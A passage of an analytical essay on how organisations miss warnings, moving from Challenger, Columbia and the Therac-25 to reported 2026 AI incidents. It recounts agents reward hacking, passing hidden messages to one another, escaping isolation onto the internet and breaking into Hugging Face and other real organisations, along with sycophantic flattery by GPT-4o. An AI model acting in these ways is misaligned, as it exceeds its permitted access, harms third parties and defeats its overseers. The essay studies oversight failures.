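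Vaughan rejects this explanation, which The Field Guide's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarises as "amoral calculation". According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she tested it by looking for broken rules and concluded that the managers had mostly followed them. But this test can't settle the matter, because NASA's rules let a manager waive a launch constraint. A manager could therefore knowingly take a risk without breaking any rule.

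The managers' beliefs at the time are better evidence. The commission found from testimony and letters that Marshall's project managers thought the joint had ample margin even with eroded rings. They also accepted delays when a written limit required one. NASA had called off the launch that same day because of crosswinds, but it had no written limit for joint temperature, and Mulloy objected to creating one on the eve of a launch.

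Normalisation therefore explains Marshall's confidence better than a deliberate gamble does. Thiokol's reversal is harder to explain without pressure, because its private discussion produced no new data on cold joints. Managers did newly argue that rings had sealed in tests even with large pieces cut out of them, but those tests did not show whether a cold ring would seal too late, as the engineers feared.

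### Having to prove danger

Pressure can also change a decision without anyone choosing to take a risk. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that on this night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He could not prove it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that it would have been wrong to conclude that all the seals would fail, since five of them held even on the day of the disaster.

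When evidence is unclear, an organisation's decision depends on where the burden of proof lies. Suppose engineers think a launch has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, but can't prove that it is safe or that it is unsafe. They will stay on the ground if the rule requires proof of safety to launch, and fly if it requires proof of danger to cancel.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. On 16 January, about a minute after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Nobody noticed until staff reviewed the launch photographs the next day (NASA, 2013). The photographs did not show how much damage the foam had done, so engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The accident board counted three requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to an extract from its report on Spaceflight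 Now.

Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for the images. She found none, and NASA withdrew its request to the military on 22 January. Nobody had asked the engineers who were analysing the foam strike. To get the images, they had to show that the damage was serious, which they could not do without the images. The board concluded that the engineers had been made to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA's usual rule was to require proof that it was safe. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

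It is uncertain whether pictures would have saved them. The journalist Tim Furniss reported that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, had testified that bureaucracy also stopped NASA from accepting a government mapping agency's offer of images. Even so, the refusal was a mistake given what managers knew at the time, because the pictures would have cost little compared with what was at stake.

Settled belief played a part in the refusal to collect evidence, though such a refusal is not quite the Semmelweis reflex. Foam had broken off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), NASA responded to one such loss in October 2002 by classing foam loss from that part of the tank, for the first time, as an "action" instead of a more serious in-flight anomaly. This normalisation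 made the engineers' burden of proof heavier, because they had to argue against a record of safe landings.

NASA was also under schedule pressure. It had promised to launch a section of the space station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers told the board there was no undue pressure. Their staff disagreed, and the board found that most of the evidence supported the staff.

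The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed both the Challenger and Columbia accidents partly to the failure of NASA's "organizational system". This is weaker support for Vaughan's account of Challenger than it looks, because, as NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes, she largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. The history of the image requests supports her account more independently, since it does not depend on her theory.

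### Keeping quiet

When Thiokol read out its new recommendation on the night before Challenger's launch, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly had already argued as hard as he could and saw no point in continuing. The next morning, Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard that Thiokol and Marshall had agreed. He later testified that he would have objected if he had known nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

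People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when they have little to lose. In an experiment published in 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser asked students to tell another participant to phone home about some news, which was either good or bad. The students were more likely to mention which it was when it was good. They had not caused the news and had no job at stake, so fear of punishment probably does not explain their reluctance.

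Fear can keep employees from raising concerns. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them in a bad light, for example as a troublemaker. Some thought speaking up would make no difference. The sample was small, and many of the concerns were about matters other than safety, such as a colleague's performance. The 85% figure also doesn't measure how often people kept quiet.

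A warning that has to go through several people can be lost even if each of them only occasionally stays silent. If four people in a row each pass on 80% of the awkward findings they receive, only 41% of the findings will get through all four, although each person can truthfully say that they usually report bad news.

A company that dislikes bad news can fail even after a warning has reached it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, uses Silicon Valley Bank as an example of a "no bad news" culture. About two and a half years before the bank collapsed, its risk department ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department then changed the assumptions in its model, which was closer to explaining the result away than to keeping silent about it.

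### Experts who assume they would know

The sociologist Ron Westrum described another way to miss a warning, which he called the fallacy of centrality. An expert hears a surprising report and reasons that, given their position, they would already know if it were true, so they see no need to investigate.

Westrum's example was child abuse. In 1946 the radiologist John Caffey described six infants with bleeding around the brain and broken limbs, whose medical histories included no injury that could explain the fractures. Most doctors did not recognise abuse as a medical problem until 1962, when Henry Kempe and his colleagues published *The Battered-Child Syndrome*. They had surveyed hospitals, and 71 reported a total of 302 cases in a single year. Westrum argued that paediatricians had resisted the diagnosis partly because they could not believe they had misjudged the parents they dealt with.

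Radiologists, who saw the X-rays but seldom knew the families, noticed the pattern first, which fits his argument. But the delay had other causes. Caffey did not openly accuse the parents, some doctors suspected unusually fragile bones, and wrongly accusing a parent could have serious consequences.

The reasoning is a fallacy only if the expert overestimates how much they would hear. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that some of her patients' parents are abusive. Having noticed no abuse should lower her estimate to 9% if she would notice it 90% of the time, but only to 47% if she would notice it 10% of the time.

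Manufacturers can make the same mistake. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how a hospital in Yakima, Washington, wrote to AECL about a patient with strange striped burns. In February 1986, AECL replied with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused them, and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". But AECL had investigated an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous summer, and a patient in Georgia had already sued the company over another.

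A month later, a man in Tyler, Texas, received a fatal overdose. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the fault and said that an overdose was impossible. According to the hospital's physicist, they also told him that they knew of no other overdoses. Three weeks later, the machine fatally injured a second patient there. The physicist and the machine's operator then worked out that the fault appeared when someone edited the treatment settings very quickly. AECL could not reproduce it until the physicist explained how fast to type.

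AECL's confidence rested on poor evidence. Leveson and Turner found that its 1983 safety analysis had excluded software errors and, without justification, put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, though it had not established what had gone wrong. The physicist in Yakima later cited this claim as one reason the hospital had not suspected an overdose.

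Therac-25 only partly fits the fallacy and the reflex, because the engineers did run tests and accepted the fault once they could reproduce it. AECL's statement that there were no other cases is harder to excuse, because the company could have checked its own files. American investigators found that AECL had no mechanism for following up accident reports, so whoever answered the hospitals may not have known about the earlier accidents. They may also have known and kept quiet. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, and that the record of how AECL developed and managed the software is incomplete.

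Kroll and colleagues cite the Therac-25 as a case of poor risk perception, in which "operators and regulators" were overconfident and incidents were ignored. They leave out the manufacturer, AECL, whose role is the most relevant to AI companies. The operators relied on AECL's assurances. In November 1985, Canada's regulator asked AECL for software changes and an independent safety check on the machine's position, and the company had not provided them when the Texas patients were injured.

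The comparison also has a technical limit. Leveson and Turner note that the accidents were unusual in involving coding errors, and engineers could reproduce the Texas fault once they knew the right keystrokes. Developers can rarely trace an AI model's behaviour to one faulty piece of code, and the same request may produce different behaviour each time. An AI company that fails to reproduce an alarming result therefore has even less reason than AECL had to call the result impossible.

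### Telling the mechanisms apart

These mechanisms can all lead to the same decision, but they usually leave different evidence behind.

| Mechanism | Who knew | Who was told | What was written down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation of deviance | Engineers and their managers | Most people who reviewed the problem | Repeated reports of the same problem, with looser limits or milder labels over time |
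| Structural secrecy | One team or level, but not the final decision-maker | The next level up, at most | A full account at the bottom and a brief one, or none, at the top |
| Reversed burden of proof | The decision-maker knew there was a doubt | Someone who could have ordered a check | Demands for proof of danger, or refused requests for tests, with no equivalent proof of safety |
| Silence | The person who saw the problem | Perhaps a trusted colleague, but nobody who could act | Little or nothing until someone asked later |
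| Fallacy of centrality | The person who made the report | An expert who felt sure of knowing already | A reply that the problem is impossible or unheard of, with no search for other cases |

The fallacy of centrality comes closest to the Semmelweis reflex, since the expert has the report but rejects it because of a belief. The best way to tell whether the expert weighed the report is to check whether they looked for other cases. If a decision-maker knowingly accepted the risk, there should be different evidence, such as a message in which they acknowledge the danger and give a reason to proceed.

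One case can fit several rows. Challenger fits the first three, and the silence at the end of the teleconference partly fits the fourth. Missing records are the hardest to interpret. If a company's files contain no warning, perhaps nobody saw the problem, or someone saw it and said nothing, or someone reported it in an unrecorded conversation. The Rogers Commission could settle such questions because it could call witnesses, while anyone studying the Therac-25 has to rely largely on letters, lawsuits and regulators' files.

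## Warnings that AI companies discounted or did not pass on

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published the most detailed public record of missed warnings at an AI company, a technical report on how its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Unlike the Rogers Commission, OpenAI was investigating itself and could choose what to leave out. Even so, the report gives dates for what staff noticed before the intrusion and what they did about it, including several entries that are embarrassing for the company.

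### Two months of warnings

OpenAI meant to keep certain AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) isolated, but they left each other messages, got onto the internet without permission and eventually broke into Hugging Face. This happened mostly while they were trying to cheat on a hacking test called ExploitGym. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

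| Date in 2026 | Events | What OpenAI's staff knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message asking other agents for help | No sign that anyone noticed |
| About 26 May | Agents get onto the internet | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and sees forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and find the message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
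| 4–6 July | An internal software service that the agents have been misusing fails | Responders discover that the service has an intruder with administrator control, take it offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | The leaders in charge of incident response don't know about the message board |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face peaks | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a breach | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
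| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool raises another alert | Responders stop the tests and connect them to the breach |

OpenAI's report has only one sentence on what the internal team saw in May, and it leaves out which team it was, whom the team told, and how serious they thought the problem was. The agents were on the internet even though OpenAI had barred them from it, so nobody had to infer a dangerous ability from a test score, and most of the usual doubts about AI tests don't apply.

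The team could still have reasonably doubted that it mattered much. Models in training often find unintended ways to earn their reward, which researchers call reward hacking, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. Staff who routinely deal with reward hacking may have seen this as just another case. That would be normalisation of deviance, but this is a guess, since OpenAI hasn't published what the team wrote at the time.

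The response on 27 June is harder to excuse. Two weeks before the worst of the intrusion, responders had established that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't have to stop the run.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The staff may have thought the activity was harmless, because ExploitGym is a hacking test and signs of hacking could have looked like a normal part of it, although the alert concerned OpenAI's own research network. They may instead have been worried but unsure whether they had the authority to stop a run. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop one, which suggests the rules were unclear in June.

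Either way, the run continued because nobody had shown a need to stop it. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they did not obtain photographs of Columbia's wing. Pausing a test run usually does little harm. If a breach would do a hundred times as much harm as a pause, a 1% chance of a breach is enough to justify pausing. It is hard to see how anyone could have been 99% sure that agents already moving through the network would stay inside it.

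OpenAI reacted quickly when the service failed in July. By the end of 6 July, responders had rebuilt it, blocked the routes they knew about and told the software's maker about the flaw. They clearly believed something had gone badly wrong, but they treated it as a fault in the software, and repairing the software did not change the models. OpenAI's later reconstruction lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses about twelve hours after the rebuilt service came online. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

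OpenAI says that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. But responders had identified the board eight days before they investigated the failure, and another team had seen it in use in May. This resembles structural secrecy, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the same people handled both alerts or whether anyone wrote a full account of the first, so it is unclear how the information got lost. The rebuild also cleared the message board from the live service, leaving less to notice afterwards.

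OpenAI learned of the intrusion about a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). When OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face, it thought it might be a victim itself. This slightly resembles an expert's assumption that they would already know if something were true, but there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI had considered whether its own models were responsible and ruled them out. Responders began stopping the test runs within six hours of the 19 July alert.

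### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on the same day. In the technical report, it says that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says that they "should have". OpenAI admits only in the post that staff fell short. The mention of hindsight is fair for the May observation, whose importance was easy to miss, but less fair for 27 June, when responders already had the main facts.

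Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" the signs. If OpenAI's account is right, its leaders missed the signs, while the on-call staff found one and didn't act on it.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), the outside investigators whom OpenAI invited in, did not check this part of OpenAI's account. They explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their scope, and nearly all the records they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what its staff knew in May and June. It had some incentive to describe the failure as poor communication, which sounds better than a decision to carry on despite a known danger. But a company trying only to protect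 itself could have left out the advice of 27 June.

### Emails about monitoring

Months before the intrusion, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times story that Business Standard published as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The Times saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the employees.

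Their warning was sound, and executives could have checked it by asking which tests were monitored. OpenAI already used systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble during many of its training runs, but it did not use them on the tests that led to the intrusion. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

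This is the clearest example in the OpenAI record of other aims outweighing a warning. In the reply that the newspaper describes, the executives answered a concern about danger by talking about the schedule, and didn't argue that the tests were safe. They may still have thought the danger was small without saying so.

The emails also complicate Constantin's report that monitoring was not running because OpenAI had underestimated the model. Both the underestimate and the release schedule could have contributed, since executives who think a model is weak will readily put the release date first, and a release date gives them a reason to keep thinking it is weak. But the schedule can't be the full explanation, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that was mainly responsible.

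OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but that it needed to improve faster, according to a Chinese account of the story by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. In the same account, staff said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman was not deeply involved. A warning could therefore reach senior executives without reaching Altman, who has the final say under OpenAI's safety framework.

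Independent security researchers told The New York Times that they had found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and that the company at first disregarded their reports. Pusateri said that OpenAI acts promptly on such reports. People outside the company cannot tell who is right without knowing when OpenAI received each report and when it fixed the flaw.

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces similar complaints back to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and its board. Some staff came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. These warnings were about outsiders stealing information, not about what models might do, and the employees were inferring the leaders' priorities. If the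 five people are right, security warnings had been reaching the board for years, so a breakdown in communication can't explain every failure at OpenAI.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI overrode a much vaguer warning and has since explained its reasons in more detail. It had updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

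OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch. Automated tests measured the model's abilities and behaviour. Safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user could do. In-house experts talked to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions with those of other users.

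The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. But some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in its launch process measured it. Its research on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, was not yet part of that process.

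OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

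How much weight the testers' impressions deserved before the launch depends on how often testers feel that a model is slightly off when nothing is wrong, not on the bad outcome. OpenAI hasn't published that rate. The remark is very weak evidence if testers make it about most updates, but if they rarely make it, OpenAI had a good reason to delay the launch and look for the cause.

A clearer mistake was to treat the A/B test as evidence against sycophancy. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model may do better in such a test than an honest one. As an example with invented numbers, if 10% of updates are sycophantic, and testers feel something is off with 60% of those but only 20% of the others, then their concern raises the probability of sycophancy from 10% to 25%. If 90% of sycophantic updates do well with users, compared with 70% of the others, a good A/B result raises the probability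 further, to 30%. As long as users prefer flattery and the two results are otherwise independent, a good result with users makes sycophancy more likely.

OpenAI could have foreseen this problem. For the update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it now thinks these ratings probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI then relied partly on the same kind of rating to evaluate the updated model.

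OpenAI partly disbelieved the testers' warning, or at least trusted its own measurements more. The company weighed the testers' impressions against other evidence, though badly, so its response doesn't look like a reflex. The testers also bore the burden of proof, with only an impression to set against figures that had never measured the problem. Roger Boisjoly faced a similar burden before the Challenger launch, when he could not put a number on his concern.

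Commercial motives may also have played a part. OpenAI's account doesn't make clear whether "positive signals from users" meant evidence that the update was good for people or a sign that they would use ChatGPT more.

### What AI company staff told Axios

In November 2026, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reported a much broader complaint. It drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Multiple employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Researchers and other staff also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

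If executives are out of touch, as some complain, the warnings aren't reaching them or they don't believe them, but executives accused of putting profits first may fully understand the danger. Mills doesn't make clear whether the same people made both complaints.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Neither reply directly answers the charge that executives underestimate the risks.

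Some public statements count against that charge. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment research, quoting an essay on pacing by chief executive Dario Amodei, wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. The essay shows that Amodei has heard the warnings, though he may still find them less urgent than his staff do.

Mills's more than two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but OpenAI and Anthropic employ thousands of people, and the most worried are probably the most willing to talk. Her sources also include people outside the companies, and she doesn't say how many called executives out of touch. Readers can't tell whether those who did had regular contact with executives. Staff have understandable reasons to stay anonymous, especially since OpenAI had fired three safety researchers the month before in a dispute over how they handled sensitive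 information.

The larger difficulty is that the testimony doesn't connect specific findings to decisions, so nobody can tell whether an executive dismissed a sound finding. The sources may be describing many dismissals, or they may just disagree with their employers about how much risk to accept.

### Earlier cases at Google and Microsoft

Employees made similar complaints when companies first rushed to compete with ChatGPT. Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, a month after a factual error in a promotional demonstration contributed to a fall of about $100 billion in its parent company's market value. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tried Bard before the release had called it a "pathological liar", and that one had urged the company not to launch it. According to Bloomberg, members of the team that reviewed AI risks had judged that Bard was not ready because it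 could cause harm, but the head of the team, Jen Gennai, overruled them.

Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it on to senior leaders, who decided to go ahead with a limited, experimental launch. Calling Bard an experiment may have been a sensible precaution, since Google restricted access at first and warned users about mistakes. It may also have been a way to release a product the reviewers thought was not ready. Google kept Bard running, improved it and renamed it Gemini in February 2024.

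In late 2023, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones tested Copilot Designer, an image generator built on an OpenAI model, in his own time and found that it could produce violent and sexualised pictures. CNBC reported in March 2024 that Microsoft had acknowledged his concerns and referred him to OpenAI, but had refused to withdraw the product. Jones said that Microsoft's lawyers had told him to take down an open letter he had posted about the problem. OpenAI said that it had investigated a technique Jones reported and found that the technique did not get past its safety systems.

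Jones then wrote to Microsoft's board and the US Federal Trade Commission. Within days of the news coverage, Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts he had complained about, so it could act on at least part of his warning without withdrawing the product. The company probably hadn't doubted that the problem was real, and publicity seems mainly to have made it treat the problem as more important.

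### Sorting the warnings

These cases are not a fair sample. OpenAI wrote its post-mortems because something had gone visibly wrong, and employees seldom tell reporters about warnings that their company handled well. If a company ignored a sound finding and no harm followed, there may be no public record of it. Counting the responses in the table below would therefore reveal little about how common each one is.

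| Warning | Closest response | Likely mechanism | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents seen on the internet, May 2026 | Never reached the leaders who could act | Structural secrecy, or silence | Whom the team told |
| Alert of 27 June 2026 | Perhaps explained as harmless | Reversed burden of proof | Why staff advised that the run need not stop |
| Signs of misbehaviour before tests resumed on 7 July 2026 | Never fully reached the leaders who could act | Structural secrecy | Whether anyone who knew about the message board objected |
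| Emails about monitoring | Outweighed by the release schedule | None needed, since executives had the warning | How serious the executives thought the danger was |
| Testers' impressions of GPT-4o | Disbelieved, after some weighing | Reversed burden of proof | How often testers raise false alarms |
| Staff testimony to Axios | Impossible to classify | Unclear | Which findings and decisions it concerns |
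| Reviewers' judgement of Bard | Probably outweighed | None needed, if Gennai's account is right | Whether the leaders thought a limited launch was safe |
| Jones's report on Copilot Designer | Probably outweighed at Microsoft, disbelieved at OpenAI | Unclear | What Microsoft's managers concluded before the publicity |

Open disbelief appears only in the GPT-4o case and in OpenAI's answer to Jones. OpenAI says it considered the evidence first in both cases. If that is true, neither was an example of the Semmelweis reflex. The emails about monitoring and the Bard launch look more like the result of weighing commercial interests. In the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, the main problem seems to have been that people with different pieces of the evidence did not put them together.

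The advice of 27 June is the best remaining candidate for the reflex. The on-call staff traced the alert to its source and correctly described what the agents were doing, whereas someone certain that a test could not escape its environment might have dismissed the alert immediately. If a settled belief misled the staff, it probably did so afterwards, when they had to decide what the activity meant.

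Any notes they made that day might show whether they considered the chance of an escape or assumed it couldn't happen. Those notes could still become public. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and that other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

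## Warnings that AI companies acted on

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test run continue because nobody had shown a need to stop it. A year earlier, Anthropic had placed the burden of proof on the opposite side. Its tests could not rule out a danger from its new model, Claude Opus 4, so it released the model under safeguards it wasn't sure were needed.

### A danger nobody could rule out

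The danger was that Claude Opus 4 might help someone make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or using such a weapon. These safeguards cover the security of the model and what users can do with it. Anthropic had decided that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but warned that later models might.

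Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists the tests, which included long virology problems, attempts to evade DNA order screening, and trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. The results did not establish that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was "not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", only that it was too close to rule out the risk.

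Acting on this finding was probably less disruptive than a long delay would have been. Anthropic launched the model with the safeguards on, aimed the usage restrictions narrowly at weapons, and could relax them if further tests showed the model didn't need them. It also had a reason to adopt the protections early whatever the tests showed, because it wanted practice with them before it had to use them.

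The case is good evidence that a company will act on an uncertain result, but weaker evidence that it can overcome the Semmelweis reflex. The finding was inconvenient, but it hardly conflicted with a settled belief, because Anthropic had already said publicly that a model like this might be coming.

### What OpenAI paused, and why

News reports in August 2026 tended to merge two decisions at OpenAI, a pause in training and a rating for its unreleased model Astra. Readers can tell the two apart from the company's own posts.

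The pause mainly followed the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then checked each job before letting it resume. The two-week halt in reinforcement learning included some of Astra's training. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

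According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's post of 18 August does give Astra's test results as a second reason for slowing down. But on 1 September OpenAI wrote that after the intrusion it had paused training to harden its systems, which makes it hard to treat the intrusion as a minor factor.

The finding about Astra was much less certain at first. On 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported this accurately. On 18 August, Fortune wrote that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but OpenAI still said only that the model "may" meet the threshold in its post that day. OpenAI did not give Astra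 a Critical rating until 1 September.

Between those dates, OpenAI checked the most obvious objection to Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The answers might have been in Astra's training data. A company looking for an excuse could have dismissed the score for that reason, but OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all of which had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so OpenAI concluded that the objection failed. In separate assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

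OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but has not given a figure for the cost. It postponed Astra's release and parts of its development, planned to limit the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and expected the safeguards to interfere with some legitimate work.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested another reason for the slowdown. Sam Altman had written that OpenAI always said it would act if capabilities outran safety, and Axios took this to suggest that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. OpenAI's published results suggest otherwise. The company built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. However,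 OpenAI published those figures after strengthening its alignment training, so an earlier version of Astra may have behaved worse.

### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in test environments built by an outside company, Irregular, gave them access.

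Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after identifying the system as real. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by the time it published on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

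The facts were certain but could be interpreted in different ways, and Anthropic first chose the more comfortable interpretation. It said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading. Its researchers had restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made little difference to what Mythos 5 did until the evidence became unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the earlier steps, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The models' behavior resembles biased assimilation.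 Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written.

Anthropic's July search had missed a set of records, which the company came across in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. The records included a fourth incident, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

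Anthropic stopped its hacking tests while it added safeguards, and paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes these measures and others that the company had taken months earlier without telling the public. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, including notes the model had written to a reviewer on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. In April, it froze changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

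Anthropic admits in the same post that when automated monitors flagged certain training environments as faulty, human reviewers wrongly rejected some of the flags as false alarms. This left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic does not explain the rejections, but it says environments had been arriving faster than its systems could vet them, so haste may have been as much a cause as the reviewers' existing beliefs.

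### A disputed doubling

Anthropic's disagreement with METR about how much AI is speeding up the company's own research is harder to classify. A large speed-up would count as a safety finding because better models can help build still better ones, leaving less time to make each one safe.

In 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI rather than from extra computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

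The two organisations had already disagreed in May, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such surveys unreliably.

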